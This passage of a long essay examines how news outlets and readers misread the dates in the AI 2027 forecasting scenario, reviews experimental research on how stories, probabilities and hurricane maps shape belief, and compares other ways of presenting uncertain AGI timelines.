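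The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* first explained, accurately, that the authors had built the scenario around 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. But it then contrasted that year with the new model's dates, the 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It called this "about a three-year delay", although superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the scenario, more than six years before 2034.

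The Independent also presented Kokotajlo's reply on X as his explanation of the new model, though he had written it in November, before the model came out. In the quoted passage, he said the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario was published, so a careful reader could have noticed that the article was measuring the delay from the wrong year.

In a shorter version of the story, The Independent dropped the words "most likely" and said the project had initially predicted that AI "could" develop superintelligence and code autonomously by 2027. This is technically true, since "could" applies to anything with a reasonable chance. But a reader who next learns that the date has moved to the 2030s will probably assume the authors had expected 2027.

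Sheridan (2026) made larger mistakes in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, an article for the business magazine Inc. She wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, that is the month after the first superhuman coder appears. Humans die in only one of the two endings, in 2030. She may have combined the month the scenario was published, April 2025, with the year in its title.

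Sheridan then reported that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034 but didn't know whether or when AI would destroy humanity. That uncertainty was not new, as humans survive in one of the scenario's two endings. Later in the article she quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that his company might "totally fail" to build an automated researcher by March 2028, but she quoted no similar caveat from Kokotajlo about 2027.

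The AI Futures Project also objected to articles in the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The new model doesn't forecast when, or whether, AI will kill anyone, but the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The Independent correctly noted that the model gave no date for AI taking over.

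In January 2026 the AI Futures Project sorted the errors into three kinds. The first was suggesting that the authors had been confident about 2027. The second was comparing the old most likely year with a new median or a date from the new model. The third was treating the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although they came from Lifland's inputs.

| Outlet | False confidence in 2027 | Old mode against a new median or model date | Lifland's figures taken for Kokotajlo's |
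|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent | | yes | yes |
| Washington Post | | yes | yes |
| Inc. | yes | | not on the list, but Sheridan did this |
| Daily Mirror | yes | yes | yes |

The Washington Post made the second mistake by comparing the year previously given as most likely with both the model's dates and the medians Kokotajlo had posted on X.

The Independent's entry in the last column of the list is a little too harsh. Its article attributed 2034 to the group's model and "around 2030" to Kokotajlo himself, though it didn't mention that the model's dates depended on whose inputs were used. Inc.'s entry is too lenient, since Sheridan stated outright that 2034 was Kokotajlo's forecast.

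The model gave 2034 for superintelligence when every input was set to Lifland's median value. This wasn't his own forecast either, because his median for AGI was January 2035 and superintelligence can't come before AGI.

### How much of the delay was real

The second mistake is easy to miss because both dates are genuine. Readers can work out its effect from the AGI medians that the AI Futures Project published in January. The group counts a year given without a month, such as "2028", as the middle of that year.

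| Comparison | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 median with January 2026 median | 2.5 years later | 3.5 years later |
| The scenario's year, 2027, with January 2026 median | 3.5 years later | 7.5 years later |
| Difference | 1 year | 4 years |

The last row shows the gap that already existed when the scenario came out. Even if Lifland had not changed his mind after April 2025, someone comparing 2027 with his median would have reported a four-year delay. This mistake makes Kokotajlo's change look about 40% larger than it was, and Lifland's more than twice as large.

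Comparing the most likely years would have been just as fair as comparing medians. Kokotajlo's most likely year moved back by only one or two years, from 2027 to 2028 or 2029.

Sheridan's readers saw Kokotajlo's date move seven years, from 2027 to 2034, when his median for AGI had moved two and a half years. Part of the difference came from using the scenario's year as the starting point. The rest came from using the more advanced milestone of superintelligence and another forecaster's inputs.

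Even a comparison of medians can mislead if the milestones differ. In a review of its own forecasts, FutureSearch compared the April 2025 medians for a superhuman coder with later medians and concluded that the other forecasters had moved closer to its own date. It showed Lifland moving from 2030 to early 2032, but the 2032 date was for an Automated Coder, a weaker milestone, so his coding forecast had probably moved later by more than the two dates suggest. For Jurkovic, it compared a 2028 median for a superhuman coder with an AGI median of the end of 2029. His AGI median in April 2025 had been in the second half of 2028, so his AGI forecast had moved by only about a year.

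The newspapers correctly reported the main news, that both men now expected AGI years later than they had in April. A headline about a delay of two or three years would have been accurate. But an article that starts from 2027 misleads readers about what the two used to believe, and this matters more for their reputation than the size of the change. A forecaster who was sure of 2027 and now expects 2034 was wrong, while one who moves from 2028 to 2030 has adjusted an uncertain estimate.

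### What came of the corrections

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It called comparing the old mode with the new median wrong "but tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. The admission was fair. In early January, a journalist could find the scenario's year in the title and the new dates on the model's website, but needed Alexander's blog post, an interview or a short LessWrong post to find Kokotajlo's old median for AGI.

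The authors had less reason to apologise for the third mistake, since a note in the top left corner of the model's website identified the inputs as Lifland's. They changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs anyway, presumably because journalists would quote him despite the note. They also published their median AGI forecasts for each year since 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland, so that anyone could make the comparison properly.

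In the comments under a copy of the AI Futures Project's post, Lifland said the team had written to the general address of each publication. Only one replied, he said, and it denied that there was anything wrong with its article. Another commenter advised writing directly to the journalists and their editors. Lifland thought it might be worth trying again with the new post, which set out the evidence in one place.

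In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved both men's forecasts earlier again. Anyone still relying on the January articles would have been wrong about the starting point and the direction of the latest change.

### Readers who knew the project well

Journalists on a deadline got the date wrong, and so did some people who had read the material closely. The LessWrong commenter who thought the story ran faster than the authors' most likely year had read it closely enough to check its predictions. Mowshowitz, who misdated Kokotajlo's move to 2028, had read both the forecasts and titotal's critique of them. The AI Futures Project noted that other people had also had trouble following how its views and its model's results had changed.

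These readers made a different mistake from the newspapers. They knew that the authors were uncertain and that a median is not a mode, but they lost track of which statistic, author or month a date belonged to. More disclaimers about uncertainty would not have helped them, but a table listing the forecaster, milestone, statistic and date of each forecast might have. The team did not publish one until January 2026.

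Other critics read the date correctly and still disagreed with it. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent that he didn't accept the scenario's timeline but thought it had started a useful discussion. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told Inc. that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like this to happen. Explaining the difference between a median and a mode would not answer either critic, because someone who understands the difference can still doubt that 2027 was plausible.

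The authors' own language has also stayed loose. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write what was most likely on the largest questions, but added that for timelines one could debate "whether that means the median or the mode or whatever". In everyday English, "most likely" can mean more likely than any other year or more likely than not, and only the first was true of 2027.

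## What experiments show about reading a single dated story

No published experiment appears to have measured how AI 2027 changed its readers' beliefs or when they thought its authors expected AGI. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other warnings about AI. Older research on how people judge stories, odds and forecast maps suggests some reasons why readers misread the scenario's date.

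### Giving a warning an earlier date

Two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tested what happens when only the date of a warning changes. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group saw no date. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

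Earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried or more supportive of any policy. The three warnings taken together raised concern about losing work to technology but didn't change policy views. The dates also had little effect on people's own forecasts of when jobs would disappear.

Only the 2060 warning significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found this date more believable. But the result doesn't prove that the 2060 warning worked better than the 2026 one, because effects of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

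If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups that large would usually detect a difference as small as 0.16 standard deviations, which for men's height is just over a centimetre. So if the date had a large effect, the experiment probably would have detected it.

The participants answered in March 2024, so 2026 was about as far away for them as 2027 was for the first readers of AI 2027. Linch's argument for an early warning is strongest if people take a danger more seriously when it might come soon, but these participants didn't. Readers of AI 2027 might react differently, because AI 2027 explains at length how each step could happen and is about losing control of AI as well as losing jobs. Menon and Zhang also didn't test how credible people found the experts' forecasts.

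### Reading and hearing about AI risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and gave each a short text chosen at random. One was an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a text much like AI 2027. The others were an essay on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about new technologies, and a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. Before reading, 42% agreed with the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

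None of the texts changed the experts' views significantly, and Aschenbrenner's had much the same effect as the news article. Asked what was wrong with their text, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and another objected to predicting the future by extending a trend. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. It suggests that a few minutes with a story about fast progress won't change many experts' minds, but it is little evidence about the general public.

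Members of the public seem to change some of their views after reading about AI's dangers. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. According to the study's Bayes factors, the data fitted a real change about 147,000 times better than no change for AI's effect on society, and about 37 times better for safety testing.

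They also asked whether AI would replace human workers, including whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. Taken together, the answers were seven times more likely if expectations had not changed than if they had. So the articles made people think worse of AI without making them expect it to take over more human work. A scenario might have the same effect, but these articles were general warnings, with no month-by-month account of how AI would reach that point. This part of the study also had no comparison group, so answering similar questions twice could account for some of the change in how people viewed AI.

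Newcomers may be easier to persuade than people who already know the arguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

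| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This fits the earlier suggestion that legislators would learn more from AI 2027 than researchers would. But the audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, Nate Soares, who is the president of MIRI and one of the paper's two authors. The survey also didn't ask about dates.

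A story can also make a danger feel closer without changing opinions much. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments, one about science funding and one about satellites, in which people worked with an AI program to imagine a future problem. The program supplied the structure and physical details, and the participants added their own point of view and feelings. They felt 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer to the problem than people who had read an expert's account of it, and 0.80 and 0.90 closer than people who had written about something unrelated.

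By subtraction, reading the expert's account made the problem feel about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations closer than writing about something unrelated did. AI 2027 probably has a similar effect on its readers. But feeling closer to a danger isn't the same as expecting it sooner, and the effects on people's attitudes were less reliable. Details can also make readers doubt a story. One participant called a 14-month wait for medical care unrealistic, and others accepted that long waits happen but not that cuts to science funding would cause them. A reader who finds one month of the scenario absurd might reject other parts of it too.

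### When added detail makes a story seem more probable

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman published experiments on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. A flood caused by an earthquake can't be more probable than a flood, because every flood caused by an earthquake is also a flood.

They put such questions to 245 students in Canada and to 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause, and estimated how likely it was to happen in 1983. The averages below are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.

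| Who answered | Outcome | Alone | With a cause | Cause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% | An earthquake in California |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union break off relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | A Soviet invasion of Poland |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% | A dramatic rise in oil prices |

The flood alone could have happened anywhere in North America, so the version with the earthquake was narrower in both place and cause. The students still gave the earthquake version the higher probability.

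Motives can have the same effect as causes. In another of their experiments, 171 students ranked what a police investigation might conclude about a convicted smuggler. 23% ranked "he killed an employee" above drug addiction, but 50% did when the option added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. AI 2027 also gives its AI a motive, which may make the takeover more convincing, although its authors thought that particular motive unlikely.

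The connection between the details matters more than their number. When asked about a man chosen at random, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. Only 29% made the same mistake when the age belonged to a different, unrelated man. A list of separate predictions for 2027 would therefore probably seem less likely than a story in which each event causes the next.

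From other problems of this kind, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that mentioning a cause or motive raises an outcome's perceived probability most when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted. They suggested that the oil question showed a smaller effect because most people think of prices anyway. Regular LessWrong readers already know the idea of AI speeding up AI research, which is new to many members of the public. If the same rule holds, the scenario should have raised the perceived probability of superhuman AI less among those readers than among people new to the idea.

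Some of that increase might be justified. Each person who answered the forecasting questions saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. People asked only about a flood may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of earthquakes. Similarly, a scenario can show readers a route to superhuman AI that they had overlooked, and it would then be reasonable for them to raise their estimate.

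The answers to the forecasting questions are also weak evidence about the effect of a story's date, because both versions of each question were about 1983. They suggest that a detailed story makes superhuman AI seem more likely, but not that readers will expect it in 2027 instead of 2031. Testing that would require at least two versions of the story with the same events and different years.

A more recent experiment only partly supports the effect. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated an earlier study, this time online with 1,032 people. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and estimated how many of 100 people like her had certain jobs or views. Those asked about bank tellers said about 10 on average, and those asked about feminist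 bank tellers said about 19.

But the effect didn't appear for a second character, James, the son of a musician and a painter. People estimated that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 in 100 were both Republicans and artists, so they correctly judged the combination to be less common. Chandrashekar and colleagues concluded that the effect may depend on context. Both questions were about whether a person fits a description, so the result for James doesn't directly contradict the results for floods and invasions. But it suggests that details may not make every story more credible.

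Having something at stake helps only a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, found that payment for correct answers multiplied the odds of avoiding the mistake by 1.4. If 30% of people answered correctly without payment, about 38% would with payment. A scenario's details may therefore still mislead an investor or official who needs to judge it correctly.

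Explaining the logic can work better, at least in a simple game. Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 students which of two sequences of dice rolls was more probable, when one contained the other. They offered an argument for each answer, and 76% of the students picked the correct one. A similar argument did much less to change people's minds about the Linda problem. A note that AGI is more likely than the story's particular route to it might help some readers, but a detailed, coherent story is probably more like the Linda problem than the dice problem.

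### When people imagine an outcome

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without new evidence. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

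Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that to imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true, and that they then notice evidence that fits it and find it harder to see the alternatives. Hirt and a co-author also describe the finding as consistent across studies in which people explain how a hypothetical outcome could happen.

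Readers of AI 2027 spend much longer imagining one course of events than Carroll's participants did, so AGI in 2027 may seem more likely to them when they finish. But they mostly follow someone else's story instead of making up their own. The experiments in *The As-If Machine* suggest this difference matters, since people who helped create a simulation felt closer to the problem than those who only read about it.

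Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, had students imagine catching an invented illness. Students thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and less likely if the symptoms were vague and hard to picture. A stolen AI model is fairly easy to picture, but an AI much better than people at everything is not, so parts of the scenario might make the outcome seem less likely.

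In Newby-Clark and colleagues' study, imagining different outcomes also did little to change students' predictions, perhaps because the students were predicting their own work and already had firm expectations about it. Someone who has never thought about AGI has weaker expectations about it.

A story may change what readers expect about events that don't happen in it. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot experiment with 42 members of a LessWrong chat group. Before estimating the chances of cooperation, about half imagined being the US president, read that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI, and decided whether to attack. This group put the chance that the two countries would both pause AI development within 100 years at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. Its estimates for three other kinds of cooperation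 were also 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the other group's.

The combined result was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the participants already knew the subject well. If the effect is real, a story about an AI race could make some readers think governments are more likely to prevent one. Those readers might then expect AGI later than they did before reading a story set in 2027.

### "Most likely" and "could"

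An option can seem more likely when its competitors are many and small. Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells demonstrated this in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (1998), using a raffle. In both versions of the raffle a person holds 21 of the 88 tickets, so the chance of winning is 24%. But the other tickets can be divided in two ways:

| Version | Tickets held by the five other players |
|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 15, 14, 13, 13, 12 |
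| One strong rival | 52, 6, 5, 2, 2 |

People thought they were more likely to win in the first version, where they held the most tickets. They seemed to compare themselves with their strongest rival instead of with all the others combined. The effect appeared mainly when they described their chances in words, and it could appear even when they knew the right percentage.

A most likely year is like the player with 21 tickets in the evenly divided raffle. In the earlier example of a forecast, 2027 has a 29% chance and the next most likely year, 2028, has 24%. Someone who compares 2027 with each other year in turn may feel that it is a good bet, even though the other years together have a 71% chance. Readers who are told that 2027 was the authors' most likely year could therefore feel surer of it than if they were given a percentage.

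But this can affect only people who know that other years were possible and that 2027 was considered the most likely, so it can't affect someone who has seen only the title. Even readers who know the forecast might be less impressed by a lead of five percentage points than by the raffle player's lead of six tickets, because 2028 comes right after 2027 and most people would regard the two as nearly the same answer.

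Headlines and summaries often say that something "could" or "can" happen. In *Can > Will* (2013), Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková gave people figures for outcomes that vary, such as how long a product lasts, and asked them to complete sentences about them. People usually chose the highest values for what "can" happen, even when few of the products lasted that long. But people who saw such a sentence without the figures thought the outcome was considerably more probable than the figures showed.

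If readers treat "could" as they treat "can", many would have taken the "could" in The Independent's shorter article to mean that the authors expected superintelligence by 2027. The effect may be weaker for AI, because many people are already sceptical of dramatic claims about it, whereas they know roughly how long batteries and shoes last and may trust a manufacturer's figure. "Could" also sounds more tentative than "can".

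### A story next to a probability

A stated probability may help some readers more than others. In *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers Varying in Numeracy* (2009), Nathan Dieckmann, Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters gave people intelligence reports about a possible terrorist attack. The reports gave the probability of the attack, and some also included a story supporting the forecast. When judging the risk, people who were good with numbers relied more on the stated probability, while those less comfortable with numbers relied more on the story.

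On this evidence, stating a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would correct the impression left by AI 2027 more for some readers than for others. But the front page gave no such figure at publication, so even the most numerate readers had to look elsewhere for one. Readers can also weigh a short report about one attack against a percentage much more easily than a long scenario with many events.

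### What people see on a hurricane map

Weather forecasters have a similar problem because they must show one expected path for a storm that could take many. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the expected path, wide enough to contain the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. Maps often show the expected path as a line down the middle of the cone.

Kenneth Broad, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues studied how people in Florida understood these maps in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (2007). Many focused on the line and paid too little attention to the cone. Before Hurricane Charley, the line pointed towards Tampa, but the storm turned early and came ashore further south, still inside the cone. Some of the people it hit were surprised.

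The year in a scenario's title may attract attention in the same way. But the line on a hurricane map marks the middle of the forecast, while 2027 was well before the middle of Lifland's forecast in April 2025. AI 2027 also had nothing as visible as a cone to show the range of other possible dates.

People don't always fix on the line, however. In *Effects of Track and Threat Information on Judgments of Hurricane Strike Probability* (2014), Hao-Che Wu, Michael Lindell and colleagues showed participants a line, a cone or both. Participants gave similar estimates of where the storm would strike with each display, and those who saw only the line still gave other places some chance. Estimating probabilities for several places may have reminded them that the storm could turn. Someone reading a story for interest has no such reminder, but a policymaker who has to plan for several possible dates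 might.

The cone on a hurricane forecast map widens with time because the forecast becomes less certain, but Ian Ruginski and colleagues (2016), in *Non-expert Interpretations of Hurricane Forecast Uncertainty Visualizations*, found that people often thought the storm itself was growing. People made this mistake less often when the map showed several possible tracks instead of a cone.

The tracks caused a different mistake. *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) found that people expected more damage at a place if one of the tracks happened to run through it. The tracks were only a sample of possible paths, so a place just beside one could be in nearly as much danger. Readers given three AI scenarios, set in 2027, 2030 and 2036, might similarly think AGI much more likely in 2030 than in 2031.

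## Other ways to present an uncertain date

A scenario writer can present an uncertain date in several ways, just as a hurricane forecaster can draw a line, a cone or several tracks, each of which people misread differently. AI 2027, its critics and the writers of other scenarios have suggested or tried several approaches, and each has a drawback, usually that it attracts less attention or takes more work.

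### Dating the story at the median

Nick wanted a story set in 2029 or 2030, and Lifland has said that the team could have moved the story to 2028 when Kokotajlo's median moved there. This would have been consistent with how the project began.

In early 2024, Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a workshop at which people had two hours to write their own scenarios. Romeo Dean took part and later printed the instructions in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025). Writers had to start from their median year for superintelligence ("or mode, if you prefer"), picture a world in which it arrived in exactly that year, and write towards it in five stages. The story could end up missing that year. A finished story was good enough if an imaginary critic could make it more plausible only by cutting details.

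The organisers let people choose either statistic. The choice made little difference for a writer with Kokotajlo's beliefs, but it could change the story's date by several years for a writer who was very unsure.

The main benefit of using the median is that readers who mistake the story's date for the authors' expectation end up about right. But a story has many dates, and putting them all at their medians can make the time between them much longer than is typical. In Lifland's January 2026 forecasts, the typical time from an Automated Coder to AGI was less than half the gap between their medians. If he wrote a story with an Automated Coder at his median for it and a typical step after that, AGI would arrive in 2033, well over a year before his median for AGI. He would have to decide which date readers care about most, probably AGI's.

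A scenario dated at the median also has to explain why AI develops more slowly. Just changing 2027 to 2030 in the chapter headings would leave three years in which nothing happens. The authors would have to describe what delayed AI, and any particular obstacle they chose might never occur. If they disagree about the forecast, they also have to decide whose median to use.

### Giving the percentile first

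The story could have opened with Alexander's phrase from Astral Codex Ten, an "80th percentile fast scenario". This would have told readers that the authors expected events to go more slowly, without changing any dates. The label would also stay accurate if the authors later changed their forecasts, since it would describe their view in April 2025, which was that events had a 20% chance of moving this fast.

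But a reader who half remembers the phrase could easily conclude that the story had an 80% chance of coming true. "We think there is about a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives this soon" means the same as the original phrase and is harder to misunderstand.

A percentile also describes only one person's forecast for one milestone. The end of 2027 was at about the 40th percentile of Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI and the 20th of Lifland's. A whole scenario has no single percentile, because it can be fast in one respect and slow in another. The authors called the pace of change within 2027 roughly their median guess, although Alexander wrote that he and some others expected automation to go more slowly too. A percentile is clearest when it applies only to the date of AGI.

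In MIRI's response to the scenario, Harms expected people to look back on it and call it too fast, because some unlikely event that the authors had left out would have happened. He knew of no way to prevent this, but he thought it best to write down a prediction of the backlash in advance. For someone with the beliefs in the lognormal illustration, the prediction would be that 2027 has a 57% chance of ending without AGI. The authors could write this in one sentence and point to it in January 2028, though it wouldn't help with people who had never read it.

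### Leaving the year out

Kokotajlo came to think that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title than "AI 2027". A title without a year can't by itself become a failed prediction, and it doesn't suggest a date to people who have only heard of the story, but it probably attracts less attention.

The team and its members still put years in their titles. Dean's story has 2032 in its title, although its superhuman coder arrives in January 2033, and the team's next large scenario was *AI 2040*.

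A writer could also remove the calendar dates from the story itself and count months from the arrival of the superhuman coder. One defender of AI 2027 on LessWrong already read it this way, expecting the events of January 2027 to happen whenever real AI agents became as capable as the ones in that chapter. The approach suits AI 2027 fairly well, since its authors were more confident about the pace of events after coding was automated than about when that would happen.

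Relative dates such as "month one" work for a shift of a year or so, but a larger shift requires a new story. In AI 2027, China is well behind in computing power and has to steal a model to keep up. By 2032 in Dean's story, China makes its own advanced chips and has 200 million robots to America's 40 million, so it has a real chance of winning. If Dean is even roughly right, the same "month one" would lead to different events in 2027 and 2033.

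### Giving a range first

Toby Ord suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters "can't rule out" transformative AI before 2030 and consider it likely by the end of the 2030s. Scientists usually keep quiet until their evidence is strong, but Ord thought this was wrong when so much is at stake and officials need whatever partial evidence exists. He thought admitting uncertainty was honest and that many audiences appreciate it, though he said he didn't yet know the best way to do it. Nick, who had raised the question, thought this style could work for policymakers but less well with his friends.

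Ord's sentence gives two dates, so readers have no single year to fix on. Its weakness is the phrase "can't rule out", which could describe a 2% chance or a 45% chance. Ord calculated from Kokotajlo's forecast that transformative AI had a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029 and a 63% chance by January 2033. The chance of it arriving before 2030 was therefore between those figures, but an official who heard only that nobody could rule it out would probably guess much lower.

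A reader of the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post recommended using "words of estimative probability" consistently. The term comes from Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who proposed fixed meanings for such words in 1964. In his scheme, "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10. In the lognormal illustration, AGI has a 43% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and an 82% chance by the end of 2029. In Kent's terms, the chances are about even that AGI arrives before 2028, and it will probably arrive before 2030. The words only help people who know the scale, so printing the percentages next to them is safer.

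Ranges become less useful as forecasters become less sure. In August 2026, Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A planner could use a range that wide to justify almost any decision, unless Lifland also gave the median, which was January 2030. A range also doesn't make people imagine how events might go, which was the scenario's purpose.

### Publishing several stories

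Several stories with different dates would keep the detail and show that the date is uncertain. Kokotajlo intended to do something like this. According to a LessWrong commenter, he said in 2025 that he had begun work on a branch set in 2032, with the same developments arriving later. Lifland also hoped to set future scenarios at later dates.

The planned companion doesn't seem to have appeared. The group's next large scenario after *AI 2027* was *AI 2040*, which has a different purpose. The group hadn't decided what to do next when it released *AI 2040* in July 2026. It wrote that another big scenario was possible, but that "these megaprojects take so much time".

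#### A 2032 Takeoff Story

Dean's own story, published in November 2025, is the closest thing to a companion. He called it his "mainline" scenario, and the date it uses was close to Lifland's median at the time. He wrote it over three Sundays and posted a rough version, partly to encourage others to do the same.

Dean left the year open at first. He advises writers to extend a few long-running trends, such as AI revenue and computing power, by three to ten years and then ask whether AI could do all of a company's coding by then. If it couldn't, they extend the trends again.

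He also had to explain why coding took until 2033 to automate. In his story, AI companies spend the late 2020s competing for users, because they need users' feedback as training data. By early 2030, AI can complete month-long tasks on an extended version of METR's original test, but only eight-hour tasks on a new test closer to real work. Companies have trouble training AI on long, complicated jobs because they lack an easy way to check the results.

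Dean's story splits after the superhuman coder arrives, according to how fast AI improves. Superintelligence comes by the end of summer 2033 in one branch and in June 2035 in the other. Dean recommends writing such branches at one's own 30th and 70th percentiles for the speed of the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence. Dean's branches show uncertainty about both the date and the outcome, while the two endings of AI 2027 showed uncertainty only about the outcome.

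However, Dean couldn't change the speed of the takeoff without changing much of the story. A fast takeoff favours the United States, which starts with more computing power, but leaves little time to make the AI safe, so in that branch the United States wins and then loses control of the AI. A slow takeoff gives China time to overtake and both countries time to learn how to control AI, so China wins and stays in charge. Readers might conclude that Dean trusts China more with AI, so he added a "major disclaimer" to say that he doesn't.

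Dean put other corrections inside the story, next to the events they concern. Beside the passage on Chinese chip-making machines, for example, he noted that experts had persuaded him that progress would be slower, and that the dates he had written were now closer to his 30th percentile than his 50th. Other authors could do the same. Anyone who reads about the event will also see the note, and the author doesn't have to rewrite anything.

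A later date protects a story from looking too early, but within a year parts of this one had begun to look too late. In the story, AI makes the leading companies' AI research 40% faster in the first half of 2030. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up progress by about 70%.

#### Five scenarios from nine questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios together in *The future of AI*, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI automates its own development or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Their names, such as "Plateau" and "Big AI", describe what happens and contain no year.

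CFG worked on the set from August 2024 to April 2025. To choose the stories, the team listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI and reduced them to nine that were reasonably independent. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

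Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an all-out AI race between the US and China without automated research. Excluding one pair of answers like this removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The team then grouped the rest into types and kept the ones it thought policymakers most needed.

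CFG's five stories contradict one another, so readers are unlikely to mistake them for one confident prediction, and CFG calls them non-predictive. But the set doesn't show how likely each story is. CFG left out futures in which powerful, freely available models cause no large-scale harm, "not because it is unlikely" but because the harmful cases matter more for policy. Readers therefore can't treat the share of stories in which an event happens as its probability.

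The scenarios also show little about timing. The nine questions are about whether something happens, not when. "Plateau" runs from 2025 to 2029 and depicts a slow future in which AI levels off by then, so it doesn't show what AGI in 2036 would look like. CFG's set is more useful than AI 2027 for testing a policy against different kinds of future, but less useful for judging how soon the policy should be ready.

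#### What a set costs

Each extra story takes real work, because a good one needs more than new dates. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a happier ending in which the world slows down for much longer than two or three months. Although they already had the first two-thirds of the story, they couldn't make the politics realistic, so they settled for a short pause that happens to be enough.

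Readers may also give the stories the wrong weights, as people do with storm tracks. Without stated probabilities, some will assume the stories are equally likely, and others will pick the middle one. The authors could prevent this by saying how much of their forecast each story represents.

### Letting a model choose the path

Scenario writers could also use a numerical model to settle some of the choices. They could draw one possible future at random, or set every uncertain input to its median, and then write up the result.

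#### Drawing a path at random

Authors could take Lifland's remark about sampling more crazy events literally. They would list surprises that could affect AI, give each one a monthly probability, and use dice or a random number generator to decide which ones happen in each month of the scenario. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance each month, as in Lifland's example, this would produce about one such event on average over the period that AI 2027 covers up to superintelligence.

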